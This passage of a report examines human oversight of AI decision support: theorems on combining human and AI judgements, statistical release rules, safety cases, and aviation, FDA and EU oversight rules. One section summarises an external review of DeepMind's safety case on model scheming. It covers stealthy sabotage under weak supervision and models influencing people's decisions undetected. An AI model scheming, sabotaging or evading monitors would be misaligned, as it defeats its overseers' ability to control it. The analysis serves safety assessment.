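The second gain is small, but it is notable because people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The players did not have to judge when to trust the AI, because the system had already removed the options the AI valued least. However, the study used only one simplified game, and the researchers optimised only the average reward. They did not limit how badly an individual game could go, and they leave safety in high-stakes uses to later work.

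The method also takes away some of the person's authority, because a player could not select a tile that the system had excluded. In a real fire, a commander might know that people are trapped in an excluded area and need to select it anyway. Adding an override would make sense, but the designers would then have to repeat the measurements, because people might also use it when the AI is right.

### Why two good judges can make a worse pair

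Straitouri and colleagues had to test people and the AI together to find the best setting. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no formula for combining their probabilities is safe in general, even when each is well calibrated. Checking calibration and applying a formula would be much easier than testing them together.

Peng and colleagues proved a theorem about yes-or-no questions, with accuracy measured as the share of correct answers. Each agent, human or AI, gives a probability of "yes" and is calibrated, so "yes" is correct in 70% of the cases to which it gives 70%. A fixed formula turns only these probabilities into one answer. The formula is "reliable" if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. The theorem shows that each reliable formula always follows one particular agent,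 as long as no agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When that agent gives exactly 50%, the formula can use either answer, provided it always uses the same one.

This example follows the construction in their proof and shows how averaging fails. A radiologist and a tool assess 18 scans, four of which show a bleed.

| Scans | Bleed? | Radiologist | Tool | Average | Answer from the average |
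|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/4 | 46% | No (wrong) |
| 1 | No | 2/3 | 0 | 33% | No |
| 6 | No | 0 | 1/4 | 13% | No |
| 2 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/3 | 46% | No (wrong) |
| 1 | No | 0 | 2/3 | 33% | No |
| 6 | No | 1/4 | 0 | 13% | No |

Both are calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives a 2/3 probability of a bleed to three scans, two of which show one, and a 1/4 probability to eight scans, two of which show one. Alone, each gets 15 scans right, with two missed bleeds and one false alarm. Averaging their probabilities gets 14 right and misses all four bleeds. Following whichever is more confident gives the same result.

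The table also shows that whenever the radiologist or the tool gives 2/3 and the other gives 1/4, there is a bleed. A rule based on that pattern gets all 18 scans right. Learning the pattern requires records of both judgements and the true answer for the same scans, so nobody could learn it by studying the radiologist and the tool separately.

The exception for certainty suggests a safer division of work, in which one agent decides and the other overrules it only when certain. A 95% probability is not enough, because an estimate that is accurate overall may be inaccurate in the cases where the agents disagree. Few people or learned models can justify complete certainty, but a formal check sometimes can. For example, if a program proves that a route crosses a hazard area on the map, blocking the route is correct as long as the map is accurate.

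Good teams are still possible under the theorem. A majority vote can beat individual voters if the voters' errors are independent, and a system can learn from joint records whom to trust in which cases. Peng and colleagues also leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, restrictions on the kinds of cases, or some other measures of success. When the measure is squared error, for instance, averaging the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent.

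*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) identifies a related limit for yes-or-no questions. Under many common measures of error, a combined probability that lies between the individual predictions cannot be more accurate than the better individual prediction in each case. To do better, the combination sometimes has to be more extreme than either.

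*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is the right thing to do. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83.1% if the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence. If they both read the same X-ray, the second flag adds much less.

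### Shared information and shared errors

Amin and colleagues measure this overlap with λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They then model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent, and so counts the shared information twice. Agarwal and colleagues observed the same mistake among radiologists. Let t, h and a be the precision of the background knowledge, the person's information and the AI's information. The person's expected squared error with the AI's advice is

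1/S + 2λa/S², where S = t + h + a

The last term is the cost of overlap. If t and h are both 1 and two thirds of the AI's information is already known to the person, the formula gives these errors:

| Precision of the AI's information | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 |

The weak AI makes the person do slightly worse, because what it adds does not make up for the double counting. With the medium AI, the pair does better than either would alone, which is complementarity. The strong AI still helps the person but would do better alone. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When it is above three quarters, the pair never beats the better of the two with these values of t and h.

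In this model, a sufficiently good AI always does better without the person, as long as the person keeps double counting. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" under those conditions. But a person who correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own would never do worse by seeing the advice. The result also does not determine who should be responsible for the decision. The lesson for designers is to train the AI to find what people miss, or at least to show which parts of its advice rest on evidence the person has already seen.

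Allowing for overlap is harder when nobody knows how good the AI is, as often happens after a new model comes out. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how their own judgements relate to the truth and to the AI's predictions, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and tends to err in the opposite direction to the person, there is a way to use its predictions that guarantees an improvement. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires

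γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is error)

Here γ measures the largest plausible amount of error shared by the AI and the person, and δ, unrelated to Cho and Sun's δ, is the weakest plausible link between the AI's predictions and the truth. The more errors the AI and the person share, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person must be.

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but a correlation of 0.963 leaves very little room for a guaranteed gain from combining the forecasts. When the researchers told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments,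 the correlation fell to −0.338. No other prompt made it negative. The model's own forecasts became worse, yet combining them with the human forecasts gave the lowest error of any prompt tested. The gain was only about 6% over the best use of the human forecasts alone.

People can also learn from experience how to combine their own judgement with the AI's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) calculates how hard this is when the person finds out the right answer after every decision. If the person has five levels of confidence and the AI has 20, the person generally has to learn the best decision for each of the 100 combinations. The task is much easier if the two are aligned, which means that "yes" never becomes less likely to be right when either becomes more confident of it. The person then has to learn only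 one threshold for each of their five levels, such as "if I am fairly sure, act when the AI gives at least 30%".

The 18 scans are aligned in this sense, so a radiologist who learned the true diagnosis every time could discover the successful rule. But a hospital may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether a scan with no reported bleed was really clear.

### What the guarantees assume

The statistical guarantees assume that future cases resemble the ones people reviewed. Suppose a release rule makes errors in 2% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones. If 5% of the released answers concern unusual cases, the overall error rate is 2.9%, and the rule can pass a test with a 5% limit. If the share of unusual cases later rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 7.4%, although neither the AI nor the rule has changed. The reviewed cases must also be independent, so 59 near-copies of one question are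 not enough.

These guarantees also assume that the model stays the same. Cho and Sun require the generator, the verifier and how they run to stay fixed from calibration through deployment. A new version may be better on average and still make more errors among the answers that the old rule would release, so the organisation has to collect new reviews. In the wildfire game, a new AI agent would value the actions differently, so the best ε could change. It could also change if the players became more skilled.

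Formal output checks are more robust to unfamiliar missions and new models, because they examine each recommendation as it appears. A check for hazard areas, for example, works in both cases, provided that the map is current and the rules still match what people want.

Finally, the statistical guarantees depend on reviewers labeling answers correctly. If reviewers miss half of the errors at random, an AI that is wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 5% of the time. In that case, 59 reviews that find no errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 10%. Reviewers probably don't miss errors at random, because a fluent answer with a subtle mistake can mislead both the verifier and the reviewer.

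Some cases have no clear label. Cho and Sun removed 377 financial questions because they could not reliably determine the right answer from the source documents. That is reasonable in an experiment, but an organisation will receive such questions in normal use. The AI may release answers to them, and the measured error rate does not cover those answers.

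## How is the evidence put together into a case for deployment?

Before deploying a decision support system, developers may have a proof about one component, an error rate estimated from reviewed answers and a study of a few dozen users. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify deployment. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it.

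*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Suppose operators rejected 60% of unsafe routes in a trial, and the safety case includes the claim that they will do the same in service. The safety case also needs an argument that the operators, routes and workload in the trial were similar enough to those in service.

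Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim or an argument. One defeater here is that the operators in the trial knew some routes would be unsafe. The aim of Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that if a defeater remains, developers should assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

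### A case for a route adviser

Suppose an AI proposes routes for uncrewed aircraft, and an operator compares each route with live camera images before approving or rejecting it. With invented numbers, the top claim is that at most one proposal in 1,000 leads to a flight through a hazard area. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows only routes that avoid every hazard on the map | Proof | A verified program checks each route before display | The map changes between the check and the display |
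| The aircraft flies only the route that was on the screen at approval | Proof | Model checking of the approval button | The finished program differs from the model |
| At most 2 in 1,000 displayed routes cross a hazard missing from the map | Statistics | About 1,500 reviewed routes, none of which crossed such a hazard | New terrain has more unmapped hazards |
| Operators reject at least 60% of those routes | Study of users | A trial with trained operators and planted hazards | Operators were more alert than in normal work |

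The proofs deal with mapped hazards and mixed-up routes. For the hazards missing from the map, the argument is a multiplication:

2 in 1,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 in 1,000

If operators rejected only 40% of those routes, the result would be 1.2 in 1,000 and the top claim would fail, although both proofs would still be correct. Confidence also drops when the two estimates are combined. If each has 95% confidence, the confidence that both are right is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

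The argument also assumes that the four claims cover every way an aircraft could enter a hazard area, which no hazard analysis can guarantee. For example, wind could blow an aircraft off an approved route. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the general problem that no current method links the safety properties people want from a whole system to requirements engineers can verify, particularly for teams of people and machines.

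According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, existing safety case templates for medical AI help to show that the AI function is safe but do not fully address how clinicians interact with it. Similarly, Jia, Verrill and colleagues argue in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* that regulatory approval gives confidence in how a company developed a tool, but that new hazards can arise from the way a hospital fits the tool into its work.

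### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Lee and colleagues, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote a case for an AI system that scores suppliers' bids, a task where nobody can mark the answers as right or wrong. In the existing process, two people independently score each bid for compliance, value for money and risk, and settle differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, an AI that uses GPT-4o replaces one of the two people and receives the bid, the policies and the scoring rules. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

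The top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Lee and colleagues measure this as a marginal risk:

marginal risk = R(AI and human) − R(two humans)

R can include many kinds of risk, such as unfairness and loss of privacy, but Lee and colleagues' figures cover only inconsistency between the two reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 2.8% between an AI and a human and 3.0% between two humans, so the marginal risk is −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also set a tolerance of 5% and report, with 95% confidence, that inconsistency between the AI and the human is below it. They conclude that agencies can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

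The 5% tolerance does not test the claim. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, but compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. An AI and a human with an inconsistency of 4.9% would pass, even though they are clearly less consistent than two humans. Applying the tolerance to the difference would be even more lenient, allowing inconsistency of up to 8%.

The gap of 0.2 points is also too small to mean much. If the percentages are shares of tenders, it is less than half a tender in 200. A rough 95% interval, treating the two sets of results as independent, runs from −3.5 to +3.1 points, which includes a doubling of the human rate. The trial gives no sign that the AI made the process less consistent, but it is too small to show that the new process is no worse.

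### When nobody knows the right answer

Agreement with a human reviewer limits the AI's errors, because whenever the AI is wrong and the human is right, the two disagree. If they disagree on 2.8% of tenders, the AI's error rate can be at most 2.8 percentage points higher than the human's. This is reassuring if the human is reliable, but if the human is wrong on 20% of tenders, the AI could be wrong on as many as 22.8%.

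Less disagreement is not always better, because one purpose of a second reviewer is to expose the first one's mistakes. Suppose reviewers accept or reject 1,000 tenders, and each reviewer makes 20 mistakes:

| | Two humans | AI and human |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders that both get wrong | 5 | 6 |
| Tenders that only one gets wrong | 15 + 15 = 30 | 14 + 14 = 28 |
| Inconsistency | 3.0% | 2.8% |

The invented numbers reproduce the published percentages. Inconsistency has fallen, but wrong decisions that nobody questions have risen from five to six. Similarly, if human reviewers have always favoured well-written bids over good ones, an AI with the same preference will look consistent.

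The trial may also differ from everyday use. Reviewers assessed the tenders independently, but the system is meant to help the remaining human with assessments and justifications. If that person reads the system's output before scoring, automation bias could increase their agreement with it. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring agreement after deployment, but this would count an increase caused by automation bias as an improvement.

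Their general template for cases without a right answer also includes evidence of whether the AI gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, how well it performs on relevant skills, and how it holds up in exercises where people try to make it fail. An agency could also plant tenders with known defects, such as a missing certificate, since those do have a right answer.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a British study with a stronger design. In two of its phases, pathologists made a diagnosis without the AI and locked their report before seeing the AI's output. Important disagreements went to adjudication before the final report was authorised. The study covered 1,613 cases at three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. Adjudication can show who was right when the pathologist and the AI disagreed, but it cannot reveal errors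 they shared. The evidence also comes from pathologists doing their normal work, so the case for deployment needs far fewer assumptions about whether the results will carry over to routine use.

### Adding proofs and keeping them current

A case that uses a model checker's result to support a claim about a real system also needs claims that the model matches the finished system and that the formula expresses the requirement. The result or either of these claims can become outdated when engineers change the design.

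Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of the updating. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down in Caution mode when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. They model the robot in PRISM, a model checker that can calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

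When an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin runs PRISM and extracts the results. It then writes a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a common format for assurance cases. The top claim is that the system satisfies the listed properties. Each property has its own claim below that, linked to the formula and to PRISM's result.

Engineers still do some of the work by hand. They tag the claims that need monitoring in use, link the results of a second model checker that verifies the robot's logic, and decide what probability of entering a forbidden zone is acceptable. Saving the properties file starts the update, so changing the model alone would apparently leave the old argument in place.

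The plugin prevents copying mistakes, but it cannot tell whether a formula means what its description claims. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here *rad* = 1 means warning-level radiation, *sw* = 1 means Caution mode, and F means "at some point". The formula therefore requires only that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during warning-level radiation at least once. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it. An assurance case that relied on the description would be wrong even though it was up to date.

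Another property rules out operator commands outside normal patrol. Like the locked approval button, this protects the robot whatever the operator does. But an operator who realises that the radiation sensor is faulty cannot override the robot's response, so the case needs a separate claim about the sensor.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part of their framework. They plan to add monitors that check assumptions while the system is in use and reopen a claim when an assumption fails. For the route adviser, a monitor could reopen the claim about operators if they rejected fewer than 60% of planted hazards.

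### Measuring the reviewer or declaring an assumption

A claim about operators needs a number to support it, which the developers may not have. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that developers either measure the success rate of human review or state it as an assumption. The researchers developed READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI.

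Like Cho and Sun's method, theirs tests a rule for deciding which of an AI's answers go to a person. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. The researchers choose the rule on one set of cases and test it on another. The rule passes if a lower confidence bound on R reaches the target.

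They tried this on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The rule sent an answer to a clinician if the AI's stated confidence was too low. No clinicians actually reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed that h was 90%. They also calculated a break-even rate, the lowest h at which the rule would still pass. These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

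| AI system | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Break-even rate for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Claude's confidence predicted its mistakes better, so it passed with fewer reviews and could pass with much weaker reviewers. GLM-5.2 would fail even with perfect reviewers, because they would see too few of its answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only because the rule sent every answer to a clinician, so its 90% accuracy is the accuracy assumed for the clinicians.

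The break-even rate turns a vague reliance on human review into a testable claim. If clinicians review 100 of the cases that a system would send them and get 80 right, their true accuracy is at least about 72%, with 95% confidence. That would be enough for Claude Sonnet 5's rule, but not for GPT-5.4's.

No evidence supports the assumed 90%, and there are reasons to expect a lower figure. A rule that works well sends people the harder cases, and experiments on error detection show that seeing an AI's wrong answer can mislead them. Chatrath and colleagues accept that the rate may change with the rule and attach no statistical confidence to the rate. A safety case that reported only "qualified at 76%" would omit the assumption on which that result depends.

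### Oversight that nobody specified

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model relied on human oversight without giving any such number. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind used tests of both abilities to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

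DeepMind set its standard for stealth by reasoning that ordinary supervision had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill to cause harm. If people supervise the model less closely than they supervise employees, it could do so with less stealth, and its poor results on the stealth tests are less reassuring.

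In their external review, Barrett and colleagues object that the published case does not specify this oversight. It leaves out who reviews the model's work, who can approve its actions, how quickly someone can intervene and how they would shut the model down. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this step "threat modelling and examples" but provided neither.

The reviewers also give examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. These cases show that ordinary checks can let a very harmful change through, although both were accidents and so do not show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

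Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems can produce more work than people can review, and that many copies of a model can fail in the same way. In one of DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

DeepMind had already listed some of these doubts, including the possibility that commercial pressure would weaken oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment, and their objection still matters to anyone who wants to reuse the argument. They recommend collecting evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic, adversarial conditions, or limiting the claim to a setting with specified oversight. The assumption could then become specific claims such as "a person reads every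 change before it reaches a live service" and "reviewers catch at least 80% of planted sabotage". These are more useful than a general appeal to oversight because evidence could show them to be false.

### Do safety cases test a system or defend it?

The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

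The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, which found that the case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise. The tender case shows how an argument can be too lenient even when its writers act in good faith. It measures something the AI did well on, uses a tolerance that would be hard to exceed, and does not examine the errors that both reviewers might share.

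Outside review may not remove the bias. Leveson has suggested that regulators who read a safety case can adopt its authors' way of thinking. In a mailing-list discussion called *NYTimes*, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft do not have the same problem. His question is fair, because anyone who evaluates evidence can be biased, with or without a safety case. Leveson apparently wrote an earlier message on the list favouring detailed rules based on historical precedent. Such rules have worked well for familiar equipment, but there is little precedent for people supervising learned systems.

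Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of these criticisms. They reject the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. This is a good reply to critics who demand such proof only for safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases work.

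Accident statistics have not settled the question either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing it with other industries gives little evidence about the effect of safety cases.

A more convincing defence, made by the Health Foundation and quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, is that writing down an argument exposes its assumptions. The DeepMind review supports this. Because DeepMind had separated its reasoning into claims, outsiders could find the one about oversight and see how little supported it. But they found it by following Leveson's advice and trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. The work took six people about four person-months in total. Their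 paper appeared in April 2026, long after Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, so it could not affect the decision to release it. Developers who want a safety case to work as a test need to arrange this kind of challenge before deployment, while they can still change or withhold the system.

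## What proof of human oversight do regulators require?

Developers can measure how often people catch a system's errors, but the rules for flight decks, clinical software and high-risk AI in Europe set no minimum rate. US aviation rules come closest to requiring tests with people. For some clinical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks mainly at what information the clinician receives. The European Union's AI Act requires designs that people can oversee effectively, but that requirement does not apply yet.

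| | US flight decks | US clinical decision support | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | A trained crew can do its tasks safely with the equipment | A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation | People can oversee the system effectively |
| Usual evidence | Anything from a comparison with approved equipment to tests with pilots | The information that the software and its labelling provide | Unsettled, because technical standards are late |
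| Tests with people | More likely for novel or complex designs | "In some cases" | Article 14 does not mention them |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2013 | Final guidance, not binding | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Testing a crew with its equipment

*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, section 25.1302 of the US federal aviation regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers of large transport aeroplanes to show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended functions. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors reasonably expected in service. This last requirement does not cover poor manual flying, recklessness, malice or actions under duress.

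The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply in a circular, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). It lists five kinds of evidence:

1. a statement that the system resembles one the FAA has already approved
2. a description of the design
3. a calculation or analysis, such as a study of what the pilot can see from the seat
4. an evaluation, which can use anything from a mock-up to a real aircraft
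5. a test, which needs equipment that matches the final design

The first three can be done without a pilot. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence when a design is novel, complex or closely tied to other systems. It considers a design more novel if it changes the crew's tasks or responsibilities. An AI co-pilot would probably meet all of these criteria.

The circular is most specific about recovery from errors. The manufacturer has to show that the crew has controls and indications for undoing an error or limiting its effects, and that the crew can be expected to use them in time. For a familiar system, a description may be enough to show that the controls and indications exist. The FAA says that trying out the procedures in a simulated flight deck "can be highly effective" for showing that the crew will use them in time. Suppose the AW609 assistant, which changes sensors if the pilot is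 silent for five seconds, had a button for changing back. The manufacturer would need to test pilots in a simulator to show that they notice the change and press the button, even though a drawing could show that the button exists.

The circular counts a mistaken decision as an error, so accepting a bad recommendation would presumably count too. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for crew performance comparable to the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic equipment failures. Manufacturers agree on their scenarios with the FAA in advance, and they may assume a trained crew. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on which scenarios they choose, as Boeing's simulator tests before the 737 MAX accidents showed. The FAA lists the circular as active, but following it is only one accepted way to comply.

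### The crew's place in hazard analysis

Another rule, section 25.1309, covers equipment failures. Manufacturers can show compliance by following two documents from the standards body SAE International, ARP4754B on development and ARP4761A on safety assessment. According to Neogi and colleagues, ARP4761A requires analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and how the failure would affect the crew, the other people on board and the aircraft. Those descriptions are based on work by a separate human-factors team.

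This division of labour can hide an assumption. For example, the human-factors team may measure a response time with no other alarm sounding, and the safety team may record the time without noting that condition.

After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two SAE committees, S-18 on development assurance and G-10 on human factors, to address the kind of problems involved. By 2025, a subcommittee, S-18H, had begun drafting reports on how specialists in the two fields should work together, starting with the analysis of what happens when a function fails. There is no agreed standard, so when past experience is not an adequate guide, manufacturers run simulator trials with pilots under their own internal procedures.

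### Rules for a pilot with a tool

Neogi and colleagues point out that all these requirements implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for operating it safely. Section 25.1302, for example, covers equipment that crew members use from their normal seats on the flight deck, so it would not cover a screen on the ground from which one operator supervises six aircraft.

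The FAA's method begins with a list of the equipment's functions and the crew tasks that go with them. Even with a pilot on board, a fixed list of tasks no longer describes the job well if control passes back and forth during the approach. For example, some electric aircraft that take off vertically are hard to control as they slow to a hover, and engineers have proposed automating that step. The hover mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, or it could slow the aircraft all the way to the hovering point. Each version affects what the pilot knows and when they can intervene.

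A lone pilot also has no colleague to cross-check decisions, so evidence from two-pilot crews may not apply to single-pilot flights. If an assistant learns when to warn each pilot, its behaviour may be predictable to the pilot who trained it but surprising to the next one.

Neogi and colleagues expect that more of the crew responses in hazard analyses for such aircraft will have to come from new studies, because there is no long record of similar operations. NASA has been running simulations with representative aircraft, automation and training to collect some of this evidence.

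### When a clinician can check the reasoning

US law treats some clinical decision support as a medical device and leaves the rest outside device regulation. The dividing line comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January, gives its current interpretation. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

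1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

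The tool that reads brain scans fails the first criterion. It is a device however well it explains itself.

Software that passes the first three criteria is then judged on the fourth. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The clinician should also see relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

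The guidance includes these examples:

| Software | What the clinician can review | Meets the fourth criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using clinical studies | Full study reports, the studies that best match the patient, and the basis for the ranking | Yes |
| Ranks depression treatments using clinical studies | The patient data used, but neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies | No |
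| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, after training on 100,000 cases | Summary results, but not the exact inputs or the variables that mattered most | No |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Too little time for a review | No |

The first two programs do nearly the same job but differ in what their developers disclose. For the cancer software, the FDA expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. It says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" of this criterion in some cases. It does not specify which cases, or what result would be good enough.

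A developer can therefore usually meet the criterion without showing that any clinician has caught a wrong recommendation. This approach is reasonable in that the law concerns what the software is intended to enable, and a developer cannot make a doctor read a study. The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first so that the clinician is not overloaded. But access to the evidence is a weak substitute for testing whether clinicians catch errors. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the study reports, and explanations seem to reduce over-reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided.

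Software that fails a criterion becomes subject to device regulation, which can include review before sale. This does not automatically lead to such a test either, and the guidance does not cover what evidence about users the review would need.

The FDA relaxed its position in 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that the law did not support. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* says that version ruled out software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of supporting a choice. The FDA still reads the third criterion this way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may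 now recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms and previous treatment.

This means developers don't have to pad a list with bad options. It also means the clinician may see only one answer to accept or reject, and the developer will presumably be the first to judge whether other answers were reasonable. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but the guidance doesn't bind the agency or developers, who may satisfy the law in another way.

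### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The human oversight rules, as amended in July 2026 and set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers may build some oversight measures into the product and identify others for the deployer to carry out.

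Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

All of these describe what the overseer should be able to do, but Article 14 does not explicitly require evidence that overseers notice errors. A regulator could still argue that people do not "effectively" oversee a system if they miss most of its mistakes, and could ask for tests on that basis. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. It sets no accuracy standard for those two people, and the rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

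The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. An inspector could check that the training mentioned automation bias, but it would be much harder to check whether a reviewer had it in mind at the end of a shift, or whether that would have changed the decision. Liu's results for the logic tutorial suggest that awareness of the bias might not change decisions.

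Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A more general duty to train staff in the use of AI became weaker in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A postponed duty without finished standards

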